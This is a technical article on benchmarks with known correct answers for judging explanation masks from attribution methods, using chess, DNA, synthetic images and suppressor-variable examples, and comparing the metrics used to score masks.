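# Benchmarks with known correct answers for explanation masks in game-playing and vision models

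## What explanation masks are and why they need test cases with known answers

An explanation mask marks which parts of a machine-learning model's input mattered for a particular output. These parts can be the pixels of a photograph or the squares of a game board. Some masks simply mark each pixel or square as important or not, while others give each one a graded score and appear as a heatmap. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make model decisions understandable, produce masks with attribution methods, which score each input feature for its importance to one output.

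Checking whether a mask is correct is hard because nobody can look up what a trained neural network used to make its decision. One approach is to build test cases where the deciding features are known in advance and compare the mask with them. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen such benchmarks for images and calls them "synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth", or SAIG.

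Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, trained a neural network to classify chess positions as "no check", "check" or "checkmate", and it got 99.02% of 10,000 unseen positions right. In one of their checkmate positions, the black queen on h5 attacks the white king on h3 along the h-file. The king cannot move to g3, because a black pawn on f4 guards that square, or to g2, because White's own pawn stands there. Removing the queen or either pawn would undo the mate, so a correct mask should mark all three. A black knight stands next to the king on g4, but judging from the diagram, the position would still be mate without it. Mücke and Pfahler show masks from four attribution methods for this position. All four clearly mark the king and the queen but give both pawns low scores.

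The photograph comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It shows a cabbage butterfly, and their mask marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. They take this as a sign that an object's surroundings can contribute to the prediction, which is quite possible, but the picture alone is not enough to determine whether they are right.

### Where the masks come from

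The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The paper's mask shows each pixel's largest absolute gradient across the colour channels. Another method, input times gradient, multiplies each input value by its gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input went to zero.

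Both methods have trouble where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, collects the gradient along the straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

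$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline is the value that counts as "absent", usually a black image for photographs. The scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x receives a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output (this arithmetic is not in their paper).

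Other methods alter the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation computes gradients layer by layer, from the output to the input. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), blocks gradients that are negative on the backward pass and gradients at units whose value was negative on the forward pass (*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, 2021). Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), passes the output score itself back through the network. Each layer redistributes the score to the layer below without changing the total, a rule that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls layer-wise conservation. Shrikumar and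 colleagues prove that for networks made of piecewise-linear units, the basic version reduces to input times gradient, provided the calculation includes the network's constant (bias) terms. Agreement between those two methods on such a network is therefore not independent confirmation.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to produce small grids of responses at each layer. The method weights the grids of one layer by their gradients for the chosen class, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are the methods image benchmarks have tested most often.

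Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The experimenter covers part of the input and records how far the output falls, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did with portions of photographs. For a model f, an input x and a part S, the score is f(x) − f(x without S). LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses its weights as the scores. Shapley-based methods come from game theory and give each feature its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, so practical versions approximate the average. A chess position has far fewer features if each piece counts as one, and *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* applies the method to a chess engine's evaluation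 in this way.

The last family looks for the mask directly. An optimiser searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's answer when random values replace all the others. Some designs instead train a second network to output a mask in one pass. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) shows how the search can fail, using a photograph of a bird. Four versions of the optimiser each found a mask whose shape formed a bird's head that was not in the photograph. The random pixels bore no relation to the chosen ones, so the mask's outline stood out and the network could detect it.

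### Is the model odd, or the method?

The network may take the two faintly marked pawns into account without the attribution methods registering it. Or it may have learned a shortcut, that a queen close to the enemy king usually means mate, in which case the masks are accurate. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that XAI methods may pick up on the queen's frequent part in checkmates while missing the subtler rules. But attribution methods learn nothing about chess, so any such pattern would have been learned by the network, and the masks could then be entirely right. The accuracy of 99.02% doesn't settle the question, because a high average doesn't show what the network used in one position.

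*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lays out the possible combinations of sound and flawed models and explanation methods. A mask that looks sensible may come from a sound model and a sound method, or from a flawed model and a flawed method whose errors happen to cancel. A mask that looks wrong may accurately depict a flawed model or misrepresent a sound one. A viewer who goes by appearances reaches the correct conclusion only when both model and method are sound. Otherwise, the viewer may distrust a model that works or trust one that doesn't, and the reviewers consider misplaced trust the worse error.

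More measurement on ordinary data may not help. A common test removes the pixels that a mask ranks highest and checks whether the model's score drops sharply. But the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A good result doesn't guarantee a good mask either. Wäldchen and colleagues report that masks found by optimisation far outperform their competitors on a test of this kind, even though these masks produced the bird's head that wasn't in the image.

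Sundararajan and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2017. No empirical test they could think of separated the effects of disturbing the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. They turned to axioms, general conditions that any attribution method should meet. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this condition, as the flat function above shows. Axioms can rule methods out, but they do not identify a single correct method, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge of their own axioms. A method can also satisfy them without anyone having checked its masks against a known correct answer.

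### Faithful and plausible masks

A mask's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model used, and its plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a mask can have one without the other. If a network relies on a leaf to recognise a butterfly, a faithful mask will mark the leaf, and many viewers will think the mask is wrong.

The reverse case is more dangerous. A procedure that ignored the network and outlined the most prominent object in each photograph would produce masks that looked excellent but contained no information about the model. Real methods are not that crude, but some of what makes their masks attractive comes from the method itself. Guided backpropagation gives sharper images than the plain gradient because its filter leaves fewer pixels with high scores, and this sharpness is not evidence that the network relied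 on the remaining pixels.

A common measure of plausibility is the share of a mask's total weight that falls inside a box people have drawn around the object. This score doesn't measure faithfulness. On the butterfly photograph, a faithful mask of a network that uses the leaf would lose points because it puts weight outside the box.

Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation, and that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. Developers who judge their own systems are prone to confirmation bias, and researchers who publish only a few examples can pick favourable ones. Dembinsky and colleagues still call human judgement the gold standard for whether an explanation helps people. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue in their review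 that studies based on human judgement assume the explanation is faithful, which has to be checked separately.

### What a controlled test supplies

Shrikumar and colleagues ran an early check of this sort in 2016, using DNA instead of images. They generated sequences of 200 letters, most of them random, and planted two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Sequences in the positive class contained both patterns, while those in the negative class contained only one of them, once or twice, so neither pattern was enough to identify the class. They trained a network on this task and compared input times gradient with their own method, DeepLIFT, which measures each unit's activity against its activity on a reference input. DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores, but input times gradient missed GATA. Because the class depended on both patterns, there was good reason to blame the method for the omission.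 On an ordinary genome, researchers might have concluded instead that the network didn't use GATA.

Image benchmarks followed from 2017 onwards. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues observe that most of the papers do not analyse earlier ones, and that the best method differs between benchmarks. None of the sixteen in their review uses a board game. Mücke and Pfahler chose chess because its rules determine the class of every position, while Wäldchen and colleagues used Connect Four to train players that could handle missing information.

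A controlled test on any material needs three things, each of which can fail: a known deciding feature, a model known to use that feature, and a score that compares the mask with the known answer.

A test case may have more than one correct mask. Mücke and Pfahler call their masks "near ground-truth" because several equally valid ones exist for any chess position. For a checkmate, the natural choice is to mark the essential pieces. For a position without check, they mark every square the opponent controls, because the king's absence from those squares proves that it is not in check. The attribution masks they print for that class look nothing like this. They conclude that the network uses other criteria. That may well be true, but if so, we can learn little about the attribution methods from the mismatch.

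The model may also ignore the feature that the designer had in mind. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the latter can show whether a mask is faithful, yet many benchmarks set their correct answer without checking which features the model uses. In 2017, Ross and colleagues built a set of 5-by-5-pixel images that a network can classify either by whether the four corner pixels share a colour or by whether the three pixels at the top middle all differ in colour. High accuracy does not reveal which rule a network has learned. The same doubt applies less strongly to the DNA test, because its network was good but not perfect. It scored 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1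 is perfect ranking, although Shrikumar and colleagues traced most of its errors to patterns that had arisen by chance in the random letters.

Even with a sound answer and a suitable model, the result can depend on how the masks are scored. Mücke and Pfahler used several distance measures to compare each method's masks with the essential pieces. For checkmate positions, Integrated Gradients was closest by Euclidean distance, at 2.8 against 10.2 for occlusion. By correlation distance, which disregards a mask's overall scale, occlusion was much closer, at 0.05 against 0.30 for Integrated Gradients.

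## What a correct mask should highlight

A benchmark must define what the correct mask should contain before it can measure how far another mask is from it. The features that determine the label in the data are often the ones the model uses, but they can differ if the model learns a shortcut. Suppose that nearly all the horse photographs in a training set carry a watermark and hardly any of the others do. A network can then label the training set well by detecting the watermark and ignoring the horse. The correct mask should mark the horse if it is meant to show what makes the label true, but only the watermark if it is meant to show what this network relies on.

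This is a practical problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) in which XAI methods helped to identify a watermark that could mislead a model in this way.

The data-based answer is also ambiguous. In the training set, the watermark predicts the label "horse" but doesn't determine it. A mask of everything statistically associated with the label would therefore include both the horse and the watermark, while a mask of what determines the label would include only the horse. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the model-based answer in their 2026 framework, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

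### Necessity, sufficiency and shared credit

If a correct mask should highlight the features a model "uses", we still need to define "use". Let [d] be the full set of d features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a subset S are present. Game theorists call v a characteristic function and S a coalition.

By one definition, a feature matters if it is necessary, meaning that removing it alone changes the output. Its score is v([d]) − v([d] \ {i}), which is what occlusion measures. Another definition requires a sufficient set of features, which fixes the output whatever the other features are. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the smallest such set as a prime implicant explanation. In logic, a prime implicant is any sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped, so there may be several, of different sizes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial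 Optimization* (2026), a survey, treats the search for sufficient sets separately from attribution methods.

Shapley values divide the output among the features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the standard formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

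The bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. It equals 1/d divided by the number of ways to choose |S| features from the other d − 1. The formula in Wäldchen and colleagues' Connect Four preprint lacks the factor 1/d, so, read literally, it makes every value d times too large. The ranking of the features stays the same, but the values add up to d times v([d]) − v(∅) when they should add up to v([d]) − v(∅) itself.

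A lamp with two switches, A and B, shows how the definitions differ. Both switches are on, the lamp is on, and an absent switch counts as off. The output is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. (The switch examples and their arithmetic do not come from the papers.)

Under the rule A AND B, the lamp goes out if either switch is turned off, so each switch has a removal score of 1. Only the two switches together are sufficient to light the lamp. The Shapley value averages what each switch adds over the two possible orders. In either order, the first switch adds nothing, because the lamp needs both, and the second adds 1, so each switch averages 0.5.

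Under A OR B, either switch alone is sufficient to keep the lamp on, so turning off just one has no effect and both removal scores are 0. In each order, the first switch adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are again both 0.5.

| Rule | Removal scores | Shapley values | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B, both on | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | {A, B} |
| A OR B, both on | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | {A} or {B} |
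| A AND (B OR C), all on | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | {A, B} or {A, C} |

The switches in A OR B are redundant because either one alone lights the lamp. Removing one switch at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, the same as if neither were wired to the lamp. Shapley values give both switches credit, but the values are identical for AND and OR, so they don't show whether the lamp needs both switches or just one. Sufficient sets distinguish the two rules, but under OR they give two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. A yes/no ground-truth mask for A OR B could mark A, B, both or neither, and each choice follows from a reasonable definition.

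Under the rule A AND (B OR C), the lamp needs switch A and at least one of B and C. This resembles a checkmate in which one piece gives check and two others guard the same escape square. Switch A adds 1 in the four of six orders where it doesn't come first, so it scores 2/3. Switch B adds 1 only in the order A, B, C, so it scores 1/6, as does C. With four redundant switches instead of two, each would score only 1/20. Applying a cut-off to turn these scores into a yes/no mask would probably remove all the redundant switches, although the lamp needs at least one of them.

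### When an absence decides the output

Suppose a lamp follows the rule A AND NOT C, and it is on because A is on and C is off. Removing A turns the lamp off. Removing C changes nothing because C is already off, so C's removal score and Shapley value are both 0, even though turning C on would turn the lamp off.

The Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose that an absent A still counts as off, but an absent C counts as on. If A comes first, it adds nothing because C is still on, and then setting C to off adds 1. If C comes first, it adds nothing, and then A adds 1. The Shapley values of A and C change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each, although the rule and the setting are the same. If an absent switch instead counts as on or off with equal probability, both values are 3/8. Their sum, 3/4, is the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/4 when both switches are unknown.

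Benchmark designers also have to decide how to treat absent features. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses images with a T-shaped block near the top left for one class and an L-shaped block near the bottom right for the other. It marks both locations as important in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. A network could still classify the images by checking only one location. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only part of the marked region and that this would be equally correct.

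### Suppressor variables

A feature can improve a prediction even if it is useless for predicting the label on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In the simplest example that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues give, the label is a signal z, which is either +1 or −1. The first feature is signal plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model given only x₂ can do no better than guess, while one given only x₁ makes mistakes when the noise outweighs the signal. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z, so it is always right.

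*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex was important to the model may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

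Some definitions of importance can rank a suppressor above the feature that contains the signal. Suppose z = 1 and η = −3, so that x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3 (this example is not in the papers). The model's output is −2 + 3 = 1, and its sign gives the right class. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to −2 and flips the class, while setting x₁ to zero changes the output to 3 and leaves the class the same. Judged by the predicted class, x₂ is therefore essential and x₁ is not, even though x₂ is pure noise and only x₁ contains any signal. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so x₁ counts against the correct class.

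In 2023, Wilming and colleagues analyzed popular methods on a slightly more general version of this problem, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (the usual approximation to Shapley values) and several others give x₂ a non-zero score. Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't reliably remove x₂, because the weight on x₂ can be more than twice the weight on x₁.

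Methods that account for correlations in the data did better. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how the two vary together. In the simple example, the output z has zero covariance with x₂, because the noise is unrelated to the signal, and a covariance of 1 with x₁ (again, this arithmetic is not in the paper).

The 2021 paper tested the same problem on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal occupied the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest. Averaged over many images, the masks from SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation all put weight on the upper right corner, which contained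 only the distractor. Some methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, gave that corner much more weight than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

Wilming and colleagues count the marks in the upper right corner as false positives. However, a linear classifier's weights show which pixels it uses, and these classifiers had substantial weights in that corner. The same marks would therefore be true positives under a model-based definition.

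### Should a mask mark the suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think a method should give non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label, a condition they call the statistical association property. This rules out suppressors, which have no such association but help a model remove unwanted influences from other features. Their main argument is that people misinterpret masks that highlight suppressors. If a mask highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a disease, researchers will usually treat the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. If it highlights sex or race in a hiring model, a regulator may suspect discrimination, although the model might be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features. Removal tests cannot expose the misunderstanding, because removing a suppressor does make the model's predictions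 worse.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" x₂ at all. They point out that in the simple example, if the noise in the world increases, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same. But if x₂ comes from its own sensor and that sensor breaks, x₂ changes alone and the output changes too. The disagreement is partly about which of these changes a mask should describe.

The model-centred view is that a mask should describe the model, so it should mark x₂. Nobody who holds this view seems to have replied directly to Haufe and Wilming, but the conclusion follows from the model-based answer that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues prefer.

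In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of filling in absent features when computing Shapley values. Interventional Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known features, which keeps the explanation "true to the model" but may give the model impossible inputs. Observational Shapley values fill in what is likely given the known features. This is "true to the data", but a feature the model never uses can receive credit because it correlates with one the model does use. They argue that the choice between the two depends on the application.

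Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear model, trained on US health survey data, that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional method gives body mass index a score of exactly zero, while the observational method gives it a non-zero score.

They then tested both methods on two practical tasks. For loan applicants, they reset up to ten features to their average values, in the order each method ranked them. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more. For the second task, they used gene activity measured in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Neither result is surprising, because the loan test measures changes in the model's output,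 while the gene test measures agreement with the features that determine the label. The gene result also depended on the type of model. The first model tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group, and the interventional ranking improved with a model that spread its weights more evenly.

Being "true to the data" in this sense doesn't satisfy Haufe and Wilming's condition either. The 2023 analysis found that observational Shapley values still mark the suppressor, x₂. Alone, x₂ provides no information about the output, so it contributes nothing when it is added first. When x₁ is already known, adding x₂ reveals how much of x₁ is noise, which changes the expected output. The Shapley value averages the contributions from both orders, so it is usually not zero.

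Read strictly, Haufe and Wilming's condition can exclude features that help determine the label. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and people leave each switch up or down at random. Both switches are essential, but neither is associated with the light on its own, so under the strict reading a mask should mark neither. XAI-TRIS contains images of this type, where the class depends on whether two shapes have the same sign or opposite signs relative to the background. Taken alone, a pixel in either shape has the same distribution in both classes (this is an inference from the design, and the paper treats the condition as satisfied). Clark and colleagues count these pixels as important, and their wording also allows features associated with the label "by construction".

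Pattern can err in the other direction, by marking a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a third sensor recorded z with a little noise of its own. The best model would not use this sensor, because x₁ − x₂ already recovers z perfectly. But the sensor's covariance with the output would be as large as that of x₁, so Pattern would mark it.

If a mask is a claim about a model, x₂ belongs in it. The suppressor papers do establish that a doctor cannot learn which features are related to a disease from even a perfectly faithful mask. Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. Newer methods aim to give the data-based answer for non-linear models. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen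 (2025) start from a local linear approximation such as LIME's and convert its weights using an approach similar to Pattern. This conversion reduced false positives on XAI-TRIS.

### The object and what sets it apart

In an image, the region that contains an object is usually larger than the region that distinguishes it from other classes. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2022) uses generated pictures of artificial cells, with ground-truth masks that give the two regions different values. The ten classes include plain round cells, round cells with a bar or a plus sign inside, rectangular cells that differ in the colour of their borders, and round cells with one, three or eight tails. Distinguishing features have the value 0.9, the rest of the cell 0.4 and the background 0.

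It is useful to separate locating a cell from explaining its classification. A mask that covers a barred cell evenly locates the cell but doesn't show why the network chose "barred" over "plain". A mask that covers only the bar does show why, but it would score poorly on a test of how well it outlines the cell.

The region that distinguishes a class depends, though, on which class it is compared with. A barred cell differs from a plain one only in its bar, but it differs from an empty image, also one of the ten classes, in the whole cell. For a plain cell, the published procedure appears to assign 0.9 to the border and 0.4 to the interior, where the bar would have been. This is defensible because the border helps to tell round cells from rectangular ones, but highlighting the empty interior would also be defensible, because the missing bar is all that separates a plain cell from a barred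 one. Tjoa and Guan concede that there may be no unique, unambiguous way to define the distinguishing features.

The values 0.4 and 0.9 are also design choices, which Tjoa and Guan did not derive from a network's behaviour. A network might recognise a three-tailed cell from its tails alone. A mask that left the body blank would then be faithful, but it would still score lower on the benchmark for missing part of the cell.

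### What a benchmark has to declare

Before designers can use a benchmark to judge a mask wrong, they have to state whether a correct mask shows what matters in the data or what the model uses. If it shows what matters in the data, they should say whether that includes everything associated with the label or only what determines it, because a watermark can be associated with a label without determining it. If it shows what the model uses, they need evidence that the model uses the features they have marked.

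This choice also limits which methods a benchmark can fairly test. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates importance from the data and the predictions alone, without querying the model. Its explanations can only be true to the data, so a test of which features the model uses would judge the method on something it was not designed to show.

The designers also need to say which output the mask explains and, where it matters, compared with which alternative. For x₁ − x₂ in the numerical example, removing x₁ changes the model's score but not the class. So x₁ should appear in a mask for the score but not in a mask of the features whose removal changes the class.

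The correct mask also depends on the benchmark's definition of importance. If a model computes A OR B and both are true, a mask that marks only A is correct when the target is a smallest sufficient set. The same mask is incomplete when the target is every feature with a positive Shapley value, and wrong when the target is the essential features, because neither A nor B is essential. Where several masks are equally correct, the benchmark's designers should accept all of them or explain why they prefer one.

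Asking for Shapley values doesn't fully specify the correct answer either. The formula has a unique solution once the value function v is fixed, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers define v differently depending on how they bring in the model, the training data and the context. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by generating data from known distributions, so that exact Shapley values can be computed as a reference in both observational and interventional versions. Computing exact values is practical only when there are few features.

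A ground-truth mask may mark exactly the pixels an explanation should highlight, or all the pixels it could correctly highlight. The 2021 suppressor benchmark marks every pixel associated with the label, but a given classifier may need only some of them. For this reason, one of Wilming and colleagues' two scores penalises an explanation much more for highlighting an unrelated pixel than for missing a related one.

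## How a mask is scored against the correct answer

Researchers have not agreed on one way to compare a mask with the ground truth. Dembinsky and colleagues collected evaluation metrics from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Researchers must also convert a method's raw output into the same form as the ground-truth mask before comparing the two, and each step of the conversion can change the result.

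### From raw scores to a grade

For a colour photograph, an attribution method usually returns three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, while the ground-truth mask has only one, so the channels must first be merged. Suppose a pixel scores +2 in red, −2 in green and 0 in blue. Adding the channels gives 0, which makes the pixel look irrelevant, but taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 2.

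Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the output. Taking absolute values treats evidence for and against the output alike. This suits a ground truth that marks everything relevant, but it doesn't penalize a method for wrongly treating a supporting feature as opposing evidence.

The scores also need a common scale. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, rescaled their masks to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this discards some information, such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, instead divided each mask by the square root of its average squared score.

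Some comparisons need a yes/no mask, so before comparing, the experimenter also picks a cut-off, such as half of the highest score. All scores above the cut-off then count equally.

### Nine ways to compare two masks

Let G be the set of cells that the ground truth marks as important. Let aᵢ be the mask's value for cell i, and let tᵢ be the correct value, which is either 1 or 0. The scores below assume that aᵢ is never negative.

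- The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring cell. The mask passes if that cell is in G.
- Top-k hits are the share of the k highest-scoring cells that are in G.
- Intersection over union (IoU) applies a cut-off to get a set M of marked cells, then divides the number of cells in both M and G by the number in either.
- The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen important cell outscores a randomly chosen unimportant one, with ties counting as half.
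- Relevance mass is the share of the mask's total score that lies inside G, or Σ aᵢ over G divided by Σ aᵢ over all cells.
- Euclidean distance is √Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ)².
- Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation given below.
- Histogram similarity rescales both masks so that each adds up to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at every cell.
- Earth mover's distance uses the same rescaling and measures the least work needed to turn one mask into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

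$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here ā and t̄ are the average values of the two masks.

Consider a row of four cells in which the first two are essential, so the truth is (1, 1, 0, 0). Mask A is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which barely registers the second cell. Mask B is (5, 5, 0, 0), which marks the right cells equally but on a different scale. Mask C is (1, 0, 0, 0), which misses the second cell entirely. (The example and its arithmetic do not come from the papers.)

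| Score | Perfect value | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Top-2 hits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| IoU, cut-off at half of maximum | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ROC area | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Relevance mass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.91 | 5.66 | 1 |
| Correlation distance | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Histogram similarity | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
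| Earth mover's distance | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

(Mask C has a three-way tie for second place, so its top-2 figure is the average over random tie-breaks.)

Euclidean distance is the only score that ranks A above B, and it does so because it depends on the scale of the masks' values. If we first divide each mask by its highest value, A's distance becomes 0.89 and B's becomes 0, which reverses the order. Mücke and Pfahler's chess masks also swapped ranks when the measure changed from Euclidean to correlation distance.

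### Which scores notice a missing feature

The pointing game and relevance mass can't detect when a mask misses an essential feature. Mask C leaves out half of the correct answer and still scores perfectly on both. Relevance mass is a form of precision, which measures how much of what the mask marks is correct. Finding omissions requires recall, the share of the important cells that the mask marks.

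When a mask misses an important cell, its ROC area and top-k hits fall only if that cell's score is no higher than an unimportant cell's. Mask A does well on both measures because its second cell's score of 0.1 is still higher than the two unimportant cells' scores of 0. If the third cell had a score of 0.2, the ROC area would fall to 0.75 and the top-2 hits to 0.5, even though the second cell's score would be unchanged.

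IoU, correlation distance, histogram similarity and earth mover's distance all penalise both A and C, as does Euclidean distance once the masks share a scale. But they can also penalise a mask that marks both cells clearly but scores them unevenly. IoU also depends on the cut-off, and A would get a perfect IoU with a cut-off at a twentieth of the maximum.

These scores also give more weight to larger features. If an image has two essential features, one covering 90 pixels and the other 10, a mask that marks the large feature perfectly and leaves the small one blank still gets an IoU of 0.9 and a ROC area of 0.95. An average over many images would hardly reveal that the method misses the small feature every time. Reporting a separate score for each essential feature is safer.

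Large ground-truth regions can give uninformative masks high scores. If an object fills 60% of an image, a mask that gives every pixel the same score has a relevance mass of 0.6, and a randomly placed maximum counts as a hit in the pointing game 60% of the time. Hedström and colleagues suspect that this is why such scores changed so little when they disrupted the input or the model.

Some benchmarks use scores designed for their own images. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of rendered birds, a body part counts as important if its share of the mask's total exceeds a fixed percentage. One score then measures whether the mask highlights parts that are sufficient for the prediction, and another measures how often it highlights irrelevant parts. BAM uses images of objects pasted into scenes and compares two models, one trained to name the object and one trained to name the scene. The object should get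 more weight in the first model's masks than in the second's. Because the score only compares the two models' masks, it doesn't require an exact value for any pixel.

Scoring a mask this way assumes that the model got its answer from the marked region. DFKI, the German research centre behind the online version of Dembinsky and colleagues' review, passes on a recommendation to score only cases where the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident, but this does not exclude models that rely on shortcuts.

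### Deleting the top-rated features

The deletion test, one of two popular tests that need no ground-truth mask, removes the top-rated features and measures how far the output falls.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, describe several versions. Pixel flipping, from Bach and colleagues, changes single pixels, while region perturbation changes whole patches. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the output over L deletion steps:

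$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the input after k deletions.

Faithfulness correlation removes sets of features and correlates the drop in the model's output with the removed features' total score. Faithfulness estimate is similar but removes one region at a time. Infidelity perturbs the input x by random amounts I, uses the mask a to predict the change in the output f, and averages the squared error, E[(I·a − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

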